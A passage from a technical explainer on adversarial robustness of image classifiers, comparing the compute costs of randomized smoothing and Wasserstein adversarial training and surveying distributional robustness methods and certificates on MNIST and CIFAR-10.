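Smoothing avoids these costs during training, because it runs no attack and the flow noise takes almost no time to generate.

Certifying the test set takes about three times as much computation as training the classifier. Training on the 60,000 MNIST digits for 200 epochs requires 12 million gradient computations, which take about as much work as 36 million forward passes. Certifying the 10,000 test digits takes 110 million forward passes.

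Which defence takes less compute overall depends on how many images the classifier will label. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with 30 Frank–Wolfe steps for 200 epochs, the attack adds 300 million gradient computations, equivalent to about 900 million forward passes. A smoothed classifier that uses 10,000 passes per image would label 90,000 images with that compute. Ignoring the time for the transport calculations, smoothing takes less compute only if the classifier labels fewer than about 90,000 images.

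A defender who only wants labels usually needs far fewer copies. The voting rule abstains if the top two labels could plausibly be tied, and at 95% confidence six unanimous votes are enough to rule that out. With 100 copies, a 61–39 split is enough. Levine and Feizi's base classifier labels 95% of digits correctly from a single noisy copy at σ = 0.01, so most digits should be easy to decide. The defender has to fix the number of copies in advance or use a stricter test that accounts for repeated checks of the votes.

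Certificates need more copies because the radius depends on how close the vote share is to 100%. On MNIST at σ = 0.01, the classifier correctly labels about 99.6% of the noisy copies of the digit with the median certified radius. The next table shows estimates of the radius that the original formula would typically certify for this digit.

| Noisy copies used to bound the vote share | Typical certified radius |
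|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0087 |
| 1,000 | 0.0117 |
| 10,000 | 0.0132 |
| 100,000 | 0.0136 |

Using a tenth of the copies therefore reduces this digit's radius by only about 11%. Digits with nearly unanimous votes lose more, because the number of copies limits their radius directly. With 1,000 copies the limit is 0.0145, compared with 0.0203 for 10,000.

### The cost of a test attack

Robust networks take longer to attack because the attack has to search at larger radii before it succeeds. Hu and colleagues needed 2.5 hours to attack their retrained MNIST network with their usual step size of 0.06, about four times as long as the standard network took. Attacking their retrained CIFAR-10 network took 4.9 hours.

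Smaller attack steps save time but can make a model look more robust than it is. With a step size of 0.02, the MNIST attack took 1.8 hours, but accuracy at a radius of about 0.5 was 49%, compared with 41% under the larger steps. On CIFAR-10, the smaller steps cut the time to 3.7 hours and changed accuracy by at most one point. Step sizes above 0.08 caused numerical problems.

The exact attack needs extra computation to repair pixels brighter than white. Wu and colleagues found that a few hundred rounds of this repair were usually enough, each with a bisection search and 10 to 20 gradient steps. That adds up to several thousand operations on the transport plan, compared with about 15 for an ordinary projection, so they recommend running the repair only once, after the attack has finished.

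Attacking a smoothed classifier takes far more computation. Classifying 10,000 noisy copies of one MNIST digit at each of 200 steps takes 2 million forward passes. With 400 steps on CIFAR-10, the total is 4 million per picture, or 4 billion for the 1,000 pictures that Levine and Feizi tested, though the attack needs fewer passes for pictures on which it succeeds early. This amount of computation is probably why they didn't use the full test set of 10,000 pictures.

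The votes account for about 96% of the network computation in this attack, since the 128 gradients at each step are equivalent to only 384 forward passes. A tester could avoid most of this computation by first checking the labels of those 128 copies, which the gradient calculation already provides, and running the full vote only when the correct label has a small lead or has lost it. The test could then use up to 27 times less computation, and the classifier would have fewer chances to abstain on a close vote.

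### Fewer copies and fewer steps

The random cuts that Levine and Feizi introduced in 2021 need no sampling, but the number of positions to try grows with the distance between cuts. Certifying an ℓ1 radius of 2.0 on CIFAR-10, or a Wasserstein radius of about 0.00065, takes at least 1,020 forward passes, about a tenth as many as flow noise takes.

The linear approximation in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* could in principle cover flow noise too, but an approximation around the original image is unlikely to be accurate when the noise is so large. At σ = 0.0002, the flow noise on a typical CIFAR-10 colour value has a standard deviation of about 60% of the full brightness range, and the noise on MNIST is larger.

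Using fewer attack steps reduces the compute needed for adversarial training. *Fast is better than free*, a 2020 paper by Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter, showed that for ℓ∞ balls, training with a single step from a random starting point can work about as well as training with a longer attack. A Wasserstein version could use the first step of Frank–Wolfe, which moves all the way to the plan that the linear minimisation oracle returns. Each training image would then need two gradients and about 15 rounds of bisection.

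A network trained against a one-step attack may learn to resist only that attack. This happens in ℓ∞ training, where researchers call it catastrophic overfitting. Hu and colleagues suspect a similar problem in networks trained with projected Sinkhorn, even though that attack used up to 50 steps, so training with a single step could easily cause it too. The defender would have to check the network against a longer attack during training.

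### The cost of combining the two

Adversarial training of a smoothed classifier needs gradients from several noisy copies at every attack step, but still only one projection. The cost per training image is therefore

attack steps × (one projection + noisy copies × one gradient),

plus the gradients for the final training update.

With 50 steps and the 128 copies that Levine and Feizi used in their test attack, each image needs 6,400 gradients per epoch. If an ordinary epoch takes one minute, an epoch of this training takes more than four days, and 200 epochs take nearly two and a half years on one card. With 30 Frank–Wolfe steps and eight copies, each image needs 240 gradients, and an epoch takes about four hours. Projected Sinkhorn's projections alone take about that long.

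Using ten steps and four copies would reduce the count to 40 gradients, about as many as ordinary adversarial training with 40 steps. But the average of four copies is a noisy estimate, with an error half the variation between single copies, compared with an eleventh for 128 copies. Ten steps may also be too few to find a strong attack. A defender could instead start from a network already trained on flow noise and add attacks only for the last few epochs. Ten such epochs would take less than two days at four hours each, although the finished classifier would still need a vote for every prediction.

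## Is training against shifts of the data distribution the same thing?

It is not the same thing. A separate line of research also combines adversarial training with the Wasserstein distance, but uses the distance to measure how far a whole collection of images has moved. Most of this work does not involve how far pixel mass moves within an image. A network can be robust to one kind of attack and vulnerable to the other.

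### One budget for all the images

In this research, each labelled image is a point, and the data distribution P is spread over those points. The attacker replaces P with a distribution Q by moving images from x to x′. The ground cost of moving one image is usually an ℓp norm of the change, ‖x − x′‖. Changing a label has infinite cost, so the attacker can alter only the image.

The distributional threat model allows any Q whose Wasserstein distance from P is at most δ. With an exponent r, that distance is

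Wᵣ(P, Q) = min over ways of matching P to Q of (average of ‖x − x′‖ʳ)^(1/r).

With r = 1, the attacker's budget limits the average change per image. With r = 2, it limits the root mean square, which counts very large changes more heavily. As r goes to infinity, it limits the change to each image separately. This is the ordinary threat model of Mądry and colleagues, which researchers in this area call pointwise.

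A distributional attacker can leave images that the network already gets wrong unchanged and change the rest more. For the same ground cost and δ, this attacker is at least as strong as a pointwise one, because changing every image by at most δ also keeps the average change within δ.

### Eight copies of one image

Suppose a dataset holds eight copies of the four-pixel row (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). One classifier misclassifies the row once the third pixel reaches 0.08, and another does so once the fourth pixel reaches 0.08. Either error requires an ℓ∞ change of 0.08. Moving that much mass from the second pixel changes the image by a Wasserstein distance of 0.08 × 1 = 0.08 if it goes to the third pixel and 0.08 × 2 = 0.16 if it goes to the fourth. The table shows how many of the eight images each classifier still gets right.

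| Attacker's budget | Classifier reading the third pixel | Classifier reading the fourth pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel transport of 0.1 for each image | 0 | 8 |
| Pixel transport of 0.1 on average | 0 | 3 |
| ℓ∞ change of 0.01 on average | 7 | 7 |

The bottom row shows the usual distributional threat. Both classifiers score the same under it, although one fails on every image under the per-image Wasserstein attack and the other on none. A distributional guarantee in ℓ∞ is therefore little evidence of robustness to pixel transport.

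The implication also fails in the other direction. The classifier that reads the fourth pixel is perfectly robust when each image has a limit of 0.1. If the attacker can pool these limits, the total of 0.8 is enough to change five images by 0.16 each, and only three images are still classified correctly.

An ℓ∞ guarantee still covers tiny movements of mass. At 8/255, a common budget in this research, it covers a Wasserstein radius of about 0.00002 on a half-grey CIFAR-10 image.

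### Putting a price on the attack

Training against the worst distribution seems to require a search over all distributions near P. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, avoided that search by charging the attacker for each change instead of setting a limit. For network weights θ, loss ℓ and an original image z₀, they define

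φ_γ(θ; z₀) = max over z of [ℓ(θ; z) − γ c(z, z₀)].

The cost c is usually the squared ℓ2 distance, and γ is the price per unit of cost. A duality theorem connects the price to a limit ρ on the average cost:

worst average loss within ρ = min over γ ≥ 0 of [γρ + average of φ_γ over the original images].

The search over distributions therefore splits into a separate search for each image, with the same penalty weight γ for all of them. Finding the best γ for a given ρ is hard with a deep network, so Sinha and colleagues fix γ and accept the resulting level of robustness.

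A large penalty weight γ also makes each search easy. Suppose the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. The loss can then curve upwards by at most L in any direction, while subtracting the penalty adds a downward curvature of at least γ. If γ is larger than L, the loss minus the penalty is concave and has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find.

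For example, suppose z is one-dimensional, the loss is sin z (so L = 1) and the cost is z²/2. With γ = 2, the attacker maximises sin z − z², which has one peak, near z = 0.45. With γ = 0.1, the attacker maximises sin z − 0.05z², which has several peaks of different heights, and the ascent may stop at a lower one.

For each training image, the defender starts at the original and takes a fixed number of gradient ascent steps on ℓ − γc (15 in the experiments), then updates the weights to lower the loss on the resulting image. The loop needs no projection because the perturbation isn't confined to a ball. Sinha and colleagues report that this method takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. They also prove that, for smooth losses and a large enough γ, it converges at about the same rate as ordinary training.

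The proof excludes networks with ReLUs, whose slope jumps at zero, so Sinha and colleagues use the exponential linear unit, which is smooth. *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) instead averages the loss over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the loss lies between 0 and M, the averaged loss is smooth with L = 2M/σ², even for a ReLU network. Halving σ makes the required penalty four times as large. The paper also proves that smoothing never raises the worst-case loss for a given budget, but its budget has to cover the noise as well as the attacker's changes, so the comparison favours smoothing.

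### A certificate on average loss

The same duality gives a certificate. For every distribution within ρ of the test set, the average loss is at most

γρ + average of φ_γ over the test images.

Suppose γ = 2, ρ = 0.02 and the average of φ_γ is 0.06. The average loss then can't exceed 0.10. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a misclassified image has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69, because the correct label has a probability of at most one half. The network therefore mislabels at most about 14% of the images, though we can't tell from the certificate which ones.

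Sinha and colleagues also prove a version of their certificate for unseen data. It adds a term for sampling error that grows with the complexity of the network. They concede that this term may be too large for security-critical applications, and they leave it out when they plot their certificates.

On MNIST, they trained a small convolutional network with γ of about 0.37. The inner problem was concave for 98% of the training digits. The network's clean accuracy was at least 99%, and it made fewer errors under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ PGD attacks than networks trained on pointwise ℓ2 attacks of matching size.

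The training also helped with changes that no attacker chose. In a simulation where a program balances a pole on a cart for up to 400 steps, Sinha and colleagues doubled the pole's mass after training. The ordinary program lasted 150 steps on average, and the one trained with their method lasted 334.

The guarantee weakens as the attacks grow, because a larger perturbation budget corresponds to a smaller penalty γ. When Sinha and colleagues roughly halved γ on MNIST, the inner problem stopped being concave for more than 10% of the digits, and the differences between the training methods shrank. Against large attacks, especially in ℓ∞, their network did worse than networks trained on pointwise ℓ∞ attacks. They say that their method becomes a heuristic like the others in this range.

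The certificate also depends on finding the true maximum for each image. If gradient ascent stops at a lower peak, the computed φ_γ is too small and the stated bound may be false. With an ℓ∞ ground cost, this can happen however large the penalty γ is, because subtracting a squared ℓ∞ distance doesn't curve the objective downwards in every direction.

### Spending more where the loss is steep

Sinha and colleagues tested their networks with pointwise attacks. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, built attacks that use the distributional budget itself. They start from what happens when δ is very small. For r = 2 and an ℓ∞ ground cost, the worst average loss is

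V(δ) = V(0) + δΥ + a remainder that shrinks faster than δ,

where Υ is the root mean square, over all images, of the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient. To first order, the best attack changes every pixel of an image by δ·‖gradient‖₁/Υ, in the direction that raises the loss.

If two images have gradients with ℓ1 norms of 1 and 3, then Υ = √((1 + 9)/2), or about 2.24. With δ = 8/255, the attacker changes the pixels of the first image by about 3.6/255 and those of the second by about 10.7/255. The root mean square of the two changes is still 8/255, but the predicted rise in the average loss is 12% higher than if both images had changed by 8/255.

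The full attack repeats this step 50 times. If the changes exceed the budget, the attack multiplies all of them by the same factor. For example, if their root mean square is 10/255, it multiplies them by 0.8. This projection takes almost no computation.

The choice of loss matters more here than in a pointwise attack. Cross-entropy is often steep on images that the network already misclassifies, so the attacker would waste budget on them. Bai and colleagues' ReDLR loss is zero for those images. For a correctly classified image, it is minus the gap between the top two scores, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. With scores of 5, 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and the attacker tries to raise it to zero.

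They tested the attack on CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist pointwise attacks. The table shows average accuracy. The pointwise figures come from AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks.

| Attack | ℓ∞, δ = 8/255 | ℓ2, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, AutoAttack | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| Distributional, cross-entropy | 61.32% | 74.62% |
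| Distributional, ReDLR | 45.46% | 61.69% |

In ℓ∞, the distributional attack with cross-entropy loss is weaker than AutoAttack, although its threat model allows more perturbations. With the ReDLR loss instead, accuracy under the distributional attack is 12 points lower than under AutoAttack. These accuracies are only upper bounds on robustness, and Bai and colleagues list stronger distributional attacks as future work.

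Pointwise scores don't reliably predict distributional ones. Under pointwise ℓ∞ attacks, the network listed as Chen2020Adversarial keeps 51.6% accuracy, and the one listed as Andriushchenko2020Understanding keeps 43.9%. Under the distributional attack the order reverses, with Chen2020Adversarial at 29.7% and Andriushchenko2020Understanding at 37.9%. A likely reason is that a network's protection for many images can extend only just beyond the pointwise limit, so a slightly larger change would fool it.

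### A fast estimate that can fail as a bound

Bai and colleagues also use the first-order formula to estimate robustness without running a long attack. Let A be clean accuracy, A_δ the accuracy under the worst distributional attack, and W₀ the average loss on misclassified images. Their lower bound is

A_δ/A ≥ (W₀ − V(δ))/(W₀ − V(0)) + a remainder that shrinks faster than δ.

If the average loss is 0.5, misclassified images have an average loss of 2.0, and the attack raises the overall average to 0.8, the formula gives (2.0 − 0.8)/(2.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. The network should then keep at least 80% of its clean accuracy.

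The calculation takes less than 1.5 seconds for 100 images, while AutoAttack takes between 3 and 40 minutes depending on the network. But nothing limits the size of the remainder at a given δ. In the pointwise ℓ∞ case at 8/255, the "lower bound" for some networks was higher than their accuracy under AutoAttack, which is impossible for a true lower bound. The formula is useful for comparing networks at small budgets, but it isn't a certificate like those from smoothing.

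### Fine-tuning networks that are already robust

Bai and colleagues proposed two training methods in 2023 without testing them. In 2025 the same four researchers tested a different method in *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks*. This method extends TRADES, a pointwise method from 2019 that adds a second term to the ordinary training loss. The added term, weighted by 6 here, penalises differences between the network's outputs on an image and on its attacked copy. The extension replaces the pointwise attack with a distributional one. The attacker uses ReDLR to choose the changes, but the defender uses cross-entropy to update the network, because ReDLR is flat on misclassified images and so gives no gradient to learn from.

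A shared budget is awkward to use in training because Υ depends on the whole training set and changes after every update. Before each batch, the researchers estimate Υ from a random tenth of the training images. They give the batch a budget of δ·Υ_B/Υ, where Υ_B is the same quantity computed on the batch alone, so batches with steeper gradients get a larger share. They then run a 20-step attack within that budget.

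They fine-tuned five RobustBench networks for up to 20 epochs on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and used another 10,000 to choose the best epoch. In some runs they reset the last layer and trained only that layer. In others they added a little noise to all the weights and trained the whole network. The next table gives each network's best distributional result at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, before and after fine-tuning.

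| Original training data | Clean | Pointwise attack | Distributional attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (TRADES, 2019) | 84.9% → 83.7% | 57.1% → 60.0% | 43.0% → 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 only (2024) | 86.5% → 85.4% | 60.1% → 62.1% | 43.8% → 53.4% |
| Extra photographs (2020) | 89.5% → 85.9% | 66.4% → 63.4% | 51.0% → 52.1% |
| 20 million synthetic pictures, 200 epochs | 92.2% → 88.9% | 70.9% → 68.7% | 53.2% → 58.0% |
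| 20 million synthetic pictures, 2,400 epochs | 92.4% → 91.5% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 52.1% → 55.9% |

For all five networks, distributional accuracy rose by 1 to 10 points and clean accuracy fell. Pointwise accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points for the two networks that had trained only on CIFAR-10 and fell by 1 to 3 points for the other three. The researchers link those three pointwise losses to the training data, since these networks had learned from far more images than the fine-tuning used. They suggest training from scratch against both kinds of attack, which would take much more computation.

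The drop in accuracy depends partly on the training settings. For the network trained for 200 epochs with synthetic images, training the last layer at a lower learning rate gave 91.1% clean, 70.3% pointwise and 57.5% distributional accuracy. This kept most of the distributional gain and lowered pointwise accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The gains may be smaller than they look. The attack used in training was close to the distributional attack used in testing, with the same loss and number of steps, so some of the improvement may be overfitting to that attack. The pointwise test also used a 20-step attack, under which the network trained on extra photographs had 66.4% accuracy, compared with 62.8% under AutoAttack. This 3.6-point difference is larger than either of the pointwise gains. The table compares each network only with the same network before the extra training, so it can't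 separate the effect of the distributional attack from that of 20 more epochs of adversarial training.

### Smoothing against a shifted distribution

Smoothing can give a guarantee on accuracy under shifts of the data distribution, however complicated the network is. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Levine, Goldstein and Feizi (2022) add noise to each image once and use the network's label for that noisy copy. They distinguish their threat model from Wasserstein attacks on single images.

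The proof has three steps. Moving an image by a distance t changes the distribution of its noisy copies, and the chance of a correct label can fall by at most some function ψ(t). Averaging over all the images limits the fall in accuracy to the average of ψ(t). Since ψ is concave, that average can't exceed ψ of the average distance. For any shift with an average distance of at most ε, therefore,

accuracy after the shift ≥ accuracy before it − ψ(ε).

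For Gaussian noise and ℓ2 distance, ψ(ε) = erf(ε/(2√2σ)), where erf is the error function. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, accuracy can fall by at most 19.7 points. An attacker can't exceed this bound by concentrating the budget on fewer images. For example, moving half of the images by 0.5 and leaving the rest alone gives the same average perturbation, but can lower accuracy by at most half of ψ(0.5), or 19.1 points.

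Certification took about 25 seconds with 100,000 samples, because a single estimate of accuracy covers the whole distribution. The method also handles changes that are very large in ℓp norm. Kumar and colleagues gave the network one randomly chosen colour channel and certified 87.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under shifts of any size that rescale the red, green and blue channels.

For ℓ2 attacks, the certificates are much lower than the accuracies that adversarial training reaches in tests. The RobustBench networks kept an average accuracy of 61.7% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. To certify as much with σ = 0.5, a smoothed classifier would need an accuracy of almost exactly 100% on single noisy copies, since ψ(0.5) is 38.3 points. With σ = 1, it would need 81.4%, but the noise on each pixel would then have a standard deviation equal to the full range from black to white. The certificate covers more, though,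 because it holds against every attack whose average change is within the budget, while the 61.7% was measured against one attack with a root-mean-square limit.

### Using pixel transport as the ground cost

The distributional threat model does not require an ℓp ground cost. If the ground cost is instead the pixel-level Wasserstein distance between the original and perturbed images, the attacker has an average budget for moving pixel mass, as in the middle row of the eight-image table.

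Kumar and colleagues' theorem already covers this case. It applies to any change whose parameters add when one change follows another, and flow plans add in this way. Shifting the Laplace noise at one pixel border by t leaves an overlap of exp(−t/(√2σ)) between the old and new distributions, and the overlaps multiply across independent borders. After the correction for diagonal steps, accuracy can fall by at most 1 − exp(−ε/σ), where ε is the average straight-line Wasserstein distance.

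Levine and Feizi's published accuracies on single noisy copies are enough to estimate the resulting guarantees on MNIST:

| σ | Accuracy on single noisy copies | Guaranteed at an average distance of 0.001 | Guaranteed at 0.005 | Guaranteed at 0.0132 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 97.9% | 80% | 35% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 95.0% | 85% | 56% | 22% |
| 0.02 | 79.7% | 75% | 58% | 31% |

At a budget of 0.0132, the per-image certificate with σ = 0.01 covers half of the digits, while the best guarantee in the table is 31%. The average budget gives the attacker more freedom, and the classifier uses one noisy copy of each image instead of a vote over many.

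Training against distribution shifts could use the same ground cost. In the exact projection of Wu and colleagues, bisection finds a separate penalty weight τ on transport for each image. A distributional attacker would use one weight for all the images, as Sinha and colleagues do with γ. Their proof that the attacker's objective has a single peak wouldn't carry over, however, because transport cost is linear in the plan and adds no downward curvature to the objective. Training would therefore have no guarantee of finding the worst case.
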